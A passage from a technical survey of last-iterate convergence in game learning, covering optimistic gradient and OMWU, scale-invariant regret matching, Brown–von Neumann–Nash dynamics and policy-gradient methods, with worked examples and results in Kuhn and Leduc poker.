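and optimistic gradient steps are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \alpha\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose both pairs of players start at (1, 0) with $\alpha = 0.3$, and the optimistic players treat the starting point as their previous position too. The first step takes both pairs to (1, 0.3). On the second step, the plain player moves $x$ to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, and the optimistic player moves it to 1 − 0.3 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.82.

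| Step | Plain $(x, y)$ | Distance from equilibrium | Optimistic $(x, y)$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.00, 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.91, 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.82, 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.87 | 1.14 | 0.55, 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.47, 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.25, 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.14, 1.23 | 1.24 | −0.03, 0.86 | 0.86 |
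| 10 | −1.50, 0.35 | 1.54 | −0.66, −0.05 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 2.13, −1.04 | 2.37 | 0.39, 0.06 | 0.39 |

The optimistic step for $x$ is the plain step plus a correction, $-\alpha(y_t - y_{t-1})$. Since $y$ has just changed by about $\alpha x$, the correction is close to $-\alpha^2 x$, which pulls $x$ towards zero. Plain steps multiply the squared distance by $1 + \alpha^2$, or 1.09 here. Optimistic steps soon multiply it by $\tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\alpha^2}\big)$, which is 0.9 here and about $1 - \alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. The correction is zero once the players stop moving, so it doesn't change their resting point. An entropy term also pulls the players inwards, but it moves the resting point because it still acts when they stop.

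The step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough. In this game, optimistic players also spiral outwards once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.58. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) recounts Popov's 1980 proof that the method converges for any $\alpha$ below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ measures how quickly payoffs change as the policies change and equals 1 in this game.

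Applying the same idea to Hedge gives the optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU):

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \pi^t(a)\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,2u^t(a) - u^{t-1}(a)\,]\big).$$

In matching pennies, with the same starting point and step size of 0.5 as earlier, OMWU has a NashConv of 0.05 after 18 steps. Hedge has a NashConv of 1.09 after the same number of steps, and magnetic mirror descent, whose uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium, has 0.10.

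### Sequential games

In *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, Lee, Kroer and Luo extended these methods to sequential games. Their algorithms work on the sequence form and differ in how they measure the distance between an old policy and a new one. The "vanilla" versions compare the whole sequence forms, while the "dilated" versions compare the action probabilities at each information state and weight each comparison by the player's own reach probability.

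| Algorithm | Distance measure | Convergence of the current policy | Unique equilibrium required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla optimistic gradient | Squared Euclidean | Exponentially fast | No |
| Dilated optimistic gradient | Squared Euclidean | Proved, but with no rate | No |
| Vanilla OMWU | KL divergence | Squared distance falls as $1/t$ | Yes |
| Dilated OMWU | KL divergence | Exponentially fast | Yes |

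The vanilla versions take a lot of computation in every round, because optimistic gradient has to project onto the set of valid sequence forms and OMWU has to solve an optimization problem. Dilated OMWU has an explicit formula, which it applies one information state at a time, working backwards from the end of the game as CFR does.

The basic proof tracks the distance to an equilibrium plus a small term for the last forecast's error. Every round lowers this total by at least a fixed fraction of how far the policies moved, measured by the same kind of divergence. The total cannot fall below zero, so the movements must shrink toward zero. If the distance is Euclidean, the policies can stop moving only at an equilibrium. But with entropy, OMWU may slow down merely because a probability is approaching zero, as Orabona explains. Lee and colleagues therefore needed a different argument for their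 two entropy-based algorithms, in which they assume that the equilibrium is unique.

This assumption excludes Kuhn poker, which has many equilibria, but it may not be necessary. Orabona has since proved that OMWU converges in every matrix game, however many equilibria it has, using a key lemma found with ChatGPT's help. The proof doesn't give a convergence rate, and it applies to strategies written as ordinary probability distributions, not in sequence form.

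All four theorems require a step size of at most $1/(8P)$, where $P$ is the number of entries in the two players' sequence forms and payoffs are scaled so that no entry of a payoff vector exceeds 1. Kuhn poker has $P = 26$, which allows steps of up to 0.0048. The team's version of Leduc ignores suits and so has 144 information states per player, which gives $P = 674$ and a limit of 0.00019. The exponential rates also contain constants that depend on the game and can be tiny. For dilated OMWU, the proof uses a lower bound on the action probabilities that shrinks exponentially in $P^2$, and $P^2$ is about 450,000 in Leduc. The theorem for dilated OMWU therefore establishes an exponential rate but gives no useful estimate of how many iterations it takes to reach a given accuracy.

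### Experiments in Kuhn and Leduc poker

Lee and colleagues compared the current policies of their algorithms with the average policy of CFR+. They reported NashConv as curves, without final values. In Kuhn poker, all four optimistic algorithms did much better than CFR+, and their curves were nearly straight, which is a sign of exponential convergence. Dilated OMWU was one of the four, although its theorem does not apply to Kuhn poker.

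In Leduc, CFR+ did best. The optimistic algorithms' current policies still moved towards equilibrium, but their curves were not straight lines as in Kuhn. The experiments left out vanilla OMWU because it was too slow to compute. These runs used steps much larger than the theorems allow, because the permitted steps take very many iterations to show any improvement. In a second set of runs, with smaller steps and on the order of 100,000 iterations, vanilla optimistic gradient and dilated OMWU again converged quickly. CFR+ updated one player at a time, which improved it considerably, whereas the optimistic algorithms updated the players simultaneously.

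These runs show that the current policy can converge in Leduc without an entropy cost. The same paper proves that CFR's current policy can diverge in rock-paper-scissors. However, *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026) obtains convergence for a form of regret matching that predicts payoffs.

Every result so far depends on exact payoffs, and sampling hands instead would weaken the effect of optimism. In the game $f(x,y) = xy$, suppose each payoff contains independent noise, with a total variance of $\sigma^2$ for the two players. In each round, the noise adds about $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the squared distance from equilibrium, and optimism removes a fraction $\alpha^2$ of that squared distance. The two balance when the distance is about $\sigma$, whatever the step size, so smaller steps do not bring the players closer. Smaller steps do help with an entropy penalty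 of fixed weight, because the penalty reduces the distance at a rate proportional to $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha^2$. This may be one reason neural-network learners have relied more on regularization than on optimism.

### Why keeping old payoffs can make convergence slow

OMWU converges in every matrix game, but no bound on its speed can hold for all games of a given size. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved this with the game

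$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + \delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the entries are payments from the row player to the column player and $\delta$ is a small positive number. With $\delta = 0.01$, the row player chooses the first action 99% of the time in equilibrium, and the column player does so 49.5% of the time.

The column player's first action earns 1 less than its second when the row player chooses the second action, but only $\delta$ more when the row player chooses the first. The column player therefore abandons its first action quickly and returns to it slowly.

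Continuous-time Hedge shows roughly what happens, because it keeps the total KL divergence from equilibrium constant. OMWU with small steps follows nearly the same path on its first lap. From a 50–50 start, the path passes through these points:

| Point on the path | Row player's first action | Column player's first action | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Column player at its lowest | 99% | 7% | 0.004 |
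| Column player back at 49.5% | $1 - e^{-70}$ | 49.5% | 0.005 |
| Column player at its highest | 99% | 92% | 0.43 |

While the column player's probability rises from 7% to 49.5%, the row player's first action is better in every round, so its lead in total payoff keeps growing. By the time the column player's probability passes its equilibrium value, the row player chooses the second action with probability $e^{-70}$. The second action is now better, but the row player hardly uses it until it has made up the whole deficit in total payoff. Meanwhile, the column player's probability keeps rising.

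With a step size of 0.1, the climb from 7% to 92% takes at least 5,000 rounds. NashConv stays below 0.01 for about the first 2,500 of them, so the players would appear to have converged. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller makes the climb about ten times longer. Cai and colleagues prove in general that, for every small enough $\delta$, NashConv is still above a fixed constant at some round later than a constant divided by $\delta$. Any proposed bound that depends only on the number of actions and the range of payoffs therefore fails for some $\delta$.

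The theorem covers optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with a constant step size and any of the usual regularizers, including squared Euclidean distance. Optimistic gradient descent uses the same squared distance but avoids the problem because it starts each update from the latest policy instead of from the total of all payoffs. Once the row player reaches 100% on the first action, projection discards any further push in that direction, so no lead builds up. When the second action becomes better, the row player can start shifting back at once and has to give up only one percentage point to return to equilibrium. Under optimistic gradient descent, the NashConv of the current policy falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every matrix game, with constants that depend only on the game's size and payoffs. Cai and colleagues conjecture that changing the step size during the run would not fix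 the slow methods, and their tests with an adaptive step size showed the same cycling.

A fixed entropy cost also makes old payoffs fade, so this lower bound does not apply to learners that have one.

In the third row of the table, NashConv is only 0.005 as the column player passes 49.5%, so the run does contain a good policy, although the KL divergence is still 0.64, the same as at the start. A later paper, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025), proves that OMWU's best iterate converges at a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ in all two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve this rate to about $T^{-1/2}$, but also show that, measured by KL divergence, even the best iterate has no rate that holds for all such games. OMWU reduces the divergence in every round, but by very little while a policy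 is close to the boundary, and the policy stays there for a long time when the equilibrium is also near the boundary.

### Playing the average policy

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a guarantee for the average policy into one for the current policy. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm privately. In round $t$ the algorithm produces a policy $x^t$, but the player plays the average of the algorithm's policies so far, $\bar x^t = \frac1t \sum_{k \le t} x^k$.

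The private algorithm needs the payoffs it would have received against the opponent's private policy, which nobody played. The player can work them out. Since the opponent also plays an average and payoffs are linear, the observed payoff vector $\bar u^t$ is the average of the private ones, so

$$u^t = t\,\bar u^t - (t-1)\,\bar u^{t-1}.$$

In matching pennies, suppose the opponent's private policy is heads in round 1 and tails in round 2, so the opponent plays heads in round 1 and a 50–50 mixture in round 2. A player who wins by matching observes that heads is worth 1 in round 1 and 0 in round 2. For round 2, the formula gives 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is what heads earns against tails, the opponent's private policy in that round.

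The private algorithms therefore behave exactly as if they played each other directly, and each player always plays the average of its private algorithm's policies. With OMWU as the private algorithm, the current policy's NashConv after any number of rounds $T$ is at most a constant times $\log d / T$, where $d$ is the larger of the two players' action counts. Some earlier guarantees apply only at a final round fixed in advance. That is easy to achieve, because a player can run any regret minimizer and switch to its average policy in that round. Cai and colleagues also report a gap in Liu and colleagues' proof of the $1/T$ rate for regularized learning, described earlier. That rate holds only for some of the iterations.

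The method needs the expected payoff of every action, including those not played. The formula multiplies errors in the observed payoffs by $t$, so at round 1,000 an error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 1 in the recovered payoffs. When players see only the payoff of the action they chose, Cai and colleagues have them repeat the $t$-th average policy for a number of games that grows as $t^4$, and convergence slows to a rate of $T^{-1/5}$.

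Some slowdown is unavoidable with such limited feedback. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that independent learners who must play well in every round cannot reduce expected NashConv faster than $T^{-1/3}$, whereas average policies achieve $T^{-1/2}$. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers the $T^{-1/2}$ rate when each player also sees the opponent's action. Both results are for matrix games.

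The reduction extends to sequential games, although Cai and colleagues give only matrix games and networks of them as examples. Their theorem allows any closed, convex set of policies if payoffs are linear in each player's policy, and the sequence form meets both conditions. Players could run CFR as the private algorithm and play its reach-weighted average in every round. They would need exact payoffs for the whole game tree, which tabular CFR computes anyway.

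The reduction helps little with neural networks, because each player still has to compute the average policy. The formula also fails for the values an actor-critic estimates. Those values are divided by the probability that chance and the opponent play towards the information state, so they are not linear in the opponent's policy.

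## When does the current policy of regret matching converge?

The current policy of ordinary regret matching is not guaranteed to converge, and in some small games it never does. Newer versions predict the next payoff and control the length of the regret vector, which lists the running regret total for each action. Their current policy converges in every matrix game and in sequential games that meet one extra condition.

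### Rock-paper-scissors and hold'em

*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* shows that CFR's current policy fails to converge on rock-paper-scissors with either regret matching or its clipped variant, regret matching+. To see why, suppose both players have regret totals of 4, 3 and 3, so each plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Because their policies are identical, both earn 0 on average, so each action's regret equals its expected payoff: 0 for rock, +0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors.

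These payoffs always sum to zero, so the totals still sum to 10, and each round moves the policy by a tenth of the payoffs. This is a plain gradient step, which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 3/10² = 1.03. After 113 rounds, NashConv has risen from 0.20 to 1.23. No total has fallen below zero by then, so regret matching+ would have produced the same policies.

CFR+ uses regret matching+ at every information state. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues used it to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a far larger game. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* reports that they found the last policy CFR+ produced better than its average policy.

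CFR+ clips negative regret totals to zero, updates the players in turn, and gives later policies more weight in the average. Only the first two affect the current policy.

Clipping lets a player return quickly to an action it had abandoned. In the earlier matrix game with a payoff of 10, the second action's large negative total regret kept the column player on the wrong action for fifteen rounds. With clipping, that total is zero when the second action becomes better in round 5, and the column player chooses it 47% of the time in round 6.

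### A game that defeats regret matching+

Faster reactions do not guarantee convergence. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran several versions on the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the entries are payments from the row player to the column player. It has a single equilibrium. The row player's probabilities are 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and the column player's are 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4.

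After 100,000 iterations, regret matching+ still had a NashConv on the order of 0.1, as did regret matching+ with alternating updates and predictive regret matching+, which adds the last payoff as a forecast before choosing a policy. The curves suggest that no earlier iterate was much better. Only predictive regret matching+ with alternating updates converged well, and there is no proof that it converges in general.

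In a matrix game, CFR+ is just regret matching+ with alternating updates, so its current policy also fails to converge here. The good result in hold'em therefore depends on something specific to that game or run, and no known theorem explains it. These runs are numerical evidence, but Cai and colleagues also prove that regret matching+ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each policy is the only best response to the other. Such an equilibrium must be deterministic, since a player who mixes two actions would do equally well with either. Kuhn poker has no deterministic equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply.

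### Smoothing and restarts

One obstacle to a proof is that when the regret vector is short, a small change in regret can change the policy sharply. If a player's total regrets for two actions are 0.01 and 0, adding 0.01 to the second changes the policy from always choosing the first action to choosing each with equal probability. If the totals are 100 and 0, the same addition barely changes the policy.

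Cai and colleagues study two smoothed algorithms that keep the sum of a player's totals at 1 or more. Extragradient regret matching+ takes a trial step, measures the regrets there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. Smooth predictive regret matching+ needs only one measurement per round instead of two because it reuses the regrets from the previous round.

The current policy of both algorithms converges to an equilibrium in every matrix game, though the theorem gives no rate. The best iterate's NashConv falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the algorithms restart each time the distance between consecutive iterates has halved, the current policy converges exponentially fast.

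The proofs rely on a regret inequality that is also used in the argument for resetting the reference policy. It states that the amounts the two players would each gain by switching alone to an equilibrium policy always sum to at least zero. The combined update therefore never points away from equilibrium, but it can be perpendicular to the direction of equilibrium, so plain steps can still circle.

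Smoothing has a practical drawback because it brings back a step size that depends on the payoffs. For the three-by-three game above, the theorem for the smooth predictive version applies only to step sizes of at most about 0.003. Ordinary regret matching has no step size to set, which is a large part of its appeal in poker, where payoffs vary greatly across the game tree.

### The regret vector's length as an inverse step size

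Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) introduced a version that predicts payoffs without needing a step size. Let $C$ be a player's vector of regret totals and $m$ a prediction of the payoffs in the coming round. The player adds the prediction and then subtracts the same number $\gamma$ from every entry:

$$v(a) = C(a) + m(a) - \gamma, \qquad \text{with } \gamma \text{ chosen so that } \lVert v^+ \rVert = \lVert C \rVert.$$

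Here $v^+$ is $v$ with negative entries set to zero, and the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The player chooses actions in proportion to $v^+$. After observing the true payoffs $u$, the player computes the regrets that the prediction missed and adds them:

$$g(a) = u(a) - m(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,[u(b) - m(b)], \qquad C \leftarrow (v + g)^+.$$

Suppose the totals are (3, 4), which have length 5, and the prediction is (2, 0). Adding them gives (5, 4), which is too long, so subtracting 1 from both entries gives (4, 3) and restores the length to 5. The probability of the first action rises from 3/7 to 4/7, or by 14 percentage points. If the totals had been (30, 40), the same prediction would have raised the probability by only 1.4 points. The policy moves about a tenth as far when the totals are ten times as long, so the length acts as an inverse step size. Multiplying every payoff in the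 game by 100 would multiply the totals by 100 and leave the policies unchanged, hence the name scale-invariant regret matching.

The vector gets longer only when the prediction is wrong. If the true payoffs in the example are (2.7, 0), the correction $g$ is (0.3, −0.4), which is at right angles to (4, 3). The new totals are (4.3, 2.6), and the squared length rises to 25.25 instead of staying at 25, as it would with a perfect prediction.

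In ordinary regret matching+, the full regrets replace $g$. If play keeps circling, the regrets stay large and the vector keeps growing, at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The steps then shrink only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is too slow to stop the motion.

### Why the length stops growing

The extra-gradient version evaluates the game twice per round, first at the policies given by the current totals, to obtain a prediction, and then at the policies played. The single-call version uses the previous round's payoffs as the prediction, so it needs only one evaluation per round.

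In the single-call version, a player's prediction error depends on how much the opponent's strategy has changed since the last round. The error is small when the opponent's regret vector is long, because the strategy then changes little. A given error also adds little length to a player's own regret vector if that vector is already long. Sullins and Kash combine these effects in a bound on the growth in length, which includes a factor of one over the product of the two players' lengths. Once that product is large enough, the lengths cannot keep increasing.

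Li and Huang (2026) prove in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that under the extra-gradient version, the current policy converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. Because the lengths converge, the policies eventually change little from round to round, and the update leaves only an equilibrium unchanged.

A game with many equilibria needs another step, because the policies could drift along the set of equilibria forever. For any equilibrium $\pi^*$, define

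$$W = \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i^*(a)\, C_i(a).$$

The regret inequality used for the smoothed algorithms implies that $W$ never decreases. $W$ is also bounded, because the lengths of the regret vectors are bounded, so it converges for every equilibrium. Suppose the policies repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one particular equilibrium. Each time they do, the regret vectors point almost exactly in the direction of that equilibrium's policies, so $W$ is close to the largest value possible for vectors of those lengths. Since $W$ and the lengths both converge, the directions of the vectors must converge to those of the equilibrium's policies.

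Li and Huang adapted this argument from *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* by Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), who prove convergence to a single equilibrium under alternating updates. For the single-call version, Sullins and Kash prove that the current policy approaches the set of equilibria under both simultaneous and alternating updates. They also show that the best iterate's NashConv falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

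### Speed and stability

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) calculate the speed of convergence near a unique equilibrium. They use the payoff matrix restricted to the actions that the equilibrium uses, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. Let $\sigma$ be a nonzero singular value of this matrix, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in one direction. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the sums of the two players' regret totals in the limit, and define the effective step size as $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$. Nearby play converges to the equilibrium if $\alpha\sigma$ is below a threshold for the largest singular value. Li and Huang find the thresholds for the single-call version.

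| Version | Payoff evaluations per round | Threshold for $\alpha\sigma$ | Fastest possible shrinkage of the error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-gradient, simultaneous | 2 | 1 | × 0.866 |
| Single-call, simultaneous | 1 | $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$ | × 0.707 |
| Single-call, alternating | 1 | $2/3 \approx 0.667$ | × 0.707 |

In matching pennies, $\sigma = 2$, so the simultaneous single-call version is stable once $\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$ exceeds about 3.5. Near the equilibrium, this version follows the same recursion as the optimistic gradient steps on $f(x,y) = xy$, so its threshold of 0.577 is the same as the step size beyond which those steps spiralled outwards.

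The smallest singular value often determines the convergence rate. When $\alpha\sigma$ is small, the simultaneous versions reduce the error by a fraction of about $(\alpha\sigma)^2/2$ per round, and the alternating version by about twice that. Convergence can therefore be very slow even though it is exponential. At $\alpha\sigma = 0.01$, simultaneous updates need about 46,000 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth.

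No theorem guarantees that a run ends up below the threshold. Li and Huang prove that limits above it are unstable, so nearly all runs that start near such a limit, with the same set of active actions, move away from it. This worsens the predictions, which lengthens the regret vectors and lowers the step size, so the method should correct itself. They also construct a family of three-by-three games in which a perfectly symmetric run converges to an unstable limit. In one of these games, floating-point rounding errors pushed the run off that path after ten rounds, and it then settled below the threshold.

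Their results on random games are consistent with this. In the first paper, all 216 games converged under the extra-gradient version. Of these, 32 reached an equilibrium exactly after a few rounds, and the other 184 ended below the threshold, the closest at 0.9985. For the 155 games in which they could fit a rate, the median ratio of predicted to measured speed was 1.000. In the second paper, 163 of the 240 games had a unique mixed equilibrium, and all 163 crossed below the threshold for the single-call version.

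Li and Huang also tested instability directly by taking simultaneous runs that had converged, shortening the regret vectors to raise the step size, and slightly perturbing the policies. All 860 trials with $\alpha\sigma$ at 0.60 or more moved away from the equilibrium, while none did at 0.50 or 0.55. When they started from alternating runs and set $\alpha\sigma$ between 0.60 and 0.65, simultaneous updates always moved away from the equilibrium and alternating updates never did, as expected from the two thresholds.

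Within 30,000 rounds, the extra-gradient version brought NashConv below 10<sup>−6</sup> and kept it there in 236 of the 240 games. The single-call version did so in 228 games with alternating updates and 218 with simultaneous updates. Predictive regret matching+ did so in 167.

### From matrix games to poker

The formulas for speed and stability apply only to matrix games. Kuhn poker is small enough to write as a 27-by-64 matrix of the players' complete plans. Li and Huang measured almost exactly the predicted speed on this matrix, although Kuhn has many equilibria and their rate theorem assumes only one. Leduc poker's matrix is far too large for the same test.

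Sullins and Kash extend their convergence theorem to CFR, with one scale-invariant learner at each information state. The game must have an equilibrium with full reach, where each player's own actions lead to each of that player's information states with positive probability. Their proof weights the regrets at each state by this probability, so it would not bound the regrets at a state with weight zero. Under this condition, the NashConv of the current policy converges to zero with both simultaneous and alternating updates, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

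Full reach is a weaker condition than having an interior equilibrium, because a player may leave an action unused if it leads to no further decision of that player. The theorem covers Kuhn poker, which has no interior equilibrium, because the second player acts only once, the first player's later decisions all follow a check, and in some equilibria the first player checks every card with positive probability. Full reach requires much more in Leduc poker, where players would have to raise, re-raise and call re-raises in the first round at least occasionally with every card, even jacks. It is unclear whether any Leduc equilibrium meets this condition.

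In Kuhn poker, the single-call version with simultaneous updates brought the NashConv of the current policy below 10<sup>−8</sup> in 114 iterations, while regret matching+ stopped improving at about 0.16. In Leduc, the scale-invariant learners oscillated for the first 20,000 iterations and then improved roughly tenfold every 10,000. The table gives Li and Huang's results for the NashConv of the current policy in Leduc after 100,000 iterations.

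| Learner at each information state | NashConv in Leduc |
|---|---|
| Regret matching+ | 0.15 |
| Single-call, simultaneous | 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Single-call, alternating | 3.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Extra-gradient | 9.0 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

The current policy of regret matching can converge to within rounding error in Leduc, without an entropy term or a step size. With a NashConv of 0.15, regret matching+ is no better than the neural learners of 2018 and 2020, even though it uses a table and exact payoffs.

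In the first paper, the extra-gradient version also reduced NashConv in larger games. NashConv fell from 4.86 to 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> in 200,000 iterations of Leduc with five ranks, and from 1.56 to 1.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> in 30,000 iterations of liar's dice with six-sided dice.

That paper also reports correlations of 0.998 for Kuhn and 0.997 for Leduc between the logarithm of NashConv and the logarithm of the squared size of the corrections $g$, summed over all information states. These correlations don't measure convergence, but they show that the two quantities shrink together. Since the algorithm already computes the sum, a researcher can use it to estimate NashConv between occasional exact measurements. In Leduc, the estimate was off by a factor of up to 3.2, and no theorem covers the relationship in sequential games. The estimate also saves little time in Leduc, where computing NashConv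 takes less than a tenth as long as one iteration, but the saving could matter in a larger game.

All these runs were tabular and used exact payoffs. If hands were sampled, the predictions would have random errors even when the players' strategies barely changed, and the regret vectors would keep growing. Li and Huang warn that noise may dominate the growth in the vectors' length, and they have no theorem for that case.

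### Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics

Another approach drops the accumulated regrets altogether. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which date from 1950, a player shifts probability towards the actions that are better than the current policy right now:

$$\dot\pi_i(a) = A_i(a)^+ - \pi_i(a) \sum_b A_i(b)^+,$$

where $A_i(a)$ is the advantage of action $a$. They are close relatives of regret matching+. If a player adds only the positive advantages to a running total and plays in proportion to the totals, the policy follows these dynamics, at a speed that falls as the totals grow. Regret matching+ adds the negative advantages as well and clips afterwards.

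In a zero-sum matrix game, the current policy converges without any entropy term. Let $V = \tfrac12 \sum_i \sum_a (A_i(a)^+)^2$, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Differentiating $V$ produces one term in which each player's movement multiplies the change in that player's payoffs. These terms cancel between the players because the game is zero-sum, leaving

$$\dot V = -\sum_i \Big(\sum_a A_i(a)^+\Big)\Big(\sum_a (A_i(a)^+)^2\Big) \le -2V^{3/2}.$$

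Solving this inequality shows that NashConv is at most $2/t$ at time $t$. In matching pennies, with the players starting at the usual 80% and 50% heads, NashConv is below 0.04 after 50 units of time, whereas the replicator dynamics never bring it below 0.60.

The pull towards equilibrium weakens quickly as play gets close, so discrete steps are a problem here too. In matching pennies, by a rough calculation, this pull balances the outward drift caused by discrete steps when NashConv is about three quarters of the step size. Reaching the exact equilibrium would require shrinking steps.

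Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, use these dynamics as an alternative to regularization and extend them to sequential games by weighting the advantages counterfactually, as CFR does. The matrix-game calculation does not carry over directly, because a counterfactual value also depends on what the player will do later in the game. The terms that cancel between the players in a matrix game therefore need not cancel in poker.

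## When does the current policy of a policy-gradient learner converge?

Policy-gradient learners, such as the actor-critics of 2018, change their policy in the direction that raises expected payoff. Recent theorems show that their current policies can get close to equilibrium in sequential games without averaging. The proofs require a tabular policy, a regularizer in the payoff, and a rule that makes the players explore every information state. No such proof exists for neural-network learners. They reach low exploitability in games thousands of times larger than Leduc, but the published scores do not establish that their policies have stopped changing.

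### Action values in place of counterfactual values

CFR's counterfactual values are hard to estimate from sampled hands. A learner whose own actions lead to an information state once in a thousand hands has to multiply the result of such a hand by 1,000, so a loss of 13 chips becomes an estimate of −13,000. Some versions of CFR avoid this by trying every action of one player in each iteration. In Stratego, that would mean visiting more than 10<sup>200</sup> information states per iteration, whereas a single sampled game visits at most about 4,000.

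Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, introduced an algorithm called QFR that does without the correction. It can learn from any of three kinds of value, which differ only in their reach probabilities:

| Value | In terms of the action value | Multiplier $m$ that gives the counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|
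| Action value | $q(s,a)$ | $B_{-i}(s)$ |
| Trajectory value | $\rho_i(s)\,B_{-i}(s)\,q(s,a)$ | $1/\rho_i(s)$ |
| Counterfactual value | $B_{-i}(s)\,q(s,a)$ | 1 |

A learner gets the trajectory value by averaging results over all its hands, counting a hand that doesn't reach $s$ as zero. QFR uses this value when it learns from sampled hands. If the values are exact, the convergence theorem also covers plain action values, the kind a critic estimates.

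The 2018 proof failed because it added up regrets with changing weights and then divided by the smallest weight. QFR's proof instead multiplies each round's regret by that round's own $m^t$ before adding. For a fixed target policy at $s$, let $D^t$ be its divergence from the current policy in round $t$, and let $\alpha(s)$ be the step size. The gain from switching to the target in one round is at most about $(D^t - D^{t+1})/\alpha(s)$. If $m$ never changed, these differences would cancel over the run except for the first and the last. Since $m$ does change, the sum leaves

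$$\sum_t \left[ \frac{m^t - m^{t-1}}{\alpha(s)} - \eta\, B_{-i}^{t-1}(s) \right] D^t,$$

where the second term comes from the regularizer. The first term explains why small steps alone could not repair the 2018 proof. Even if the weights drift slowly, in proportion to the step size, dividing by $\alpha(s)$ can leave a constant amount per round, and the total then grows in proportion to $T$. The regularizer subtracts something in every round too, and QFR makes sure that it subtracts enough.

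This requires every action to keep a minimum probability, so that $B_{-i}(s)$ stays away from zero. It also requires smaller step sizes for earlier decisions than for later ones, because the weights at $s$ depend on decisions made earlier in the hand. The required ratio between step sizes depends on the game and on $\eta$. If it were ten to one between consecutive decisions, the last of the eight decisions in a long Leduc hand would need steps ten million times as large as the first.

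With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the mean divergence from the regularized equilibrium over a run of $T$ iterations is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. At least one iterate must therefore be that close. No more than a tenth of the iterates can have a divergence over ten times the mean, so a policy drawn at random from the run is probably close to the equilibrium, but the bound does not guarantee that the last iterate is.

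QFR's regularizer weights the penalty at each state by both players' reach probabilities, so it can be estimated from a sampled hand by summing the penalties at the states visited. With entropy as the penalty, this is the undivided, zero-sum payoff term used by Perolat and colleagues. Their proof for that term covers only continuous time.

Liu and colleagues tested QFR on sampled play in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice with four-sided dice and a small version of Hex with hidden moves. Over 100 runs per game, it had lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and sampled versions of CFR and CFR+ in all four. Another regret-based method did slightly better in liar's dice, with an exploitability of 0.167 against QFR's 0.174. These runs used the same step size at every information state, which the theorem does not allow, so its conditions may be stricter than practice requires.

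### A theorem for the last iterate

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved convergence of the current policy itself. Their theorems cover three ways of storing and updating it:

| Version | What the table stores | Regularizer | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Action probabilities | Squared Euclidean | Gradient step, then projection |
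| Softmax | Logits | Entropy | Gradient step on the logits, then projection |
| Natural gradient | Logits | Entropy | Gradient step rescaled to the policy |

Apart from a final projection, the natural-gradient update is

$$\pi^{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\alpha q_\eta(s,a)},$$

where $q_\eta$ includes the regularizer. For small steps this is almost the same as MMD with a uniform magnet.

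The players take turns updating their policies, and one uses larger steps than the other. The faster player stays close to a best response, so the slower player is in effect improving its own worst-case payoff. This removes the lag between the players that causes cycling.

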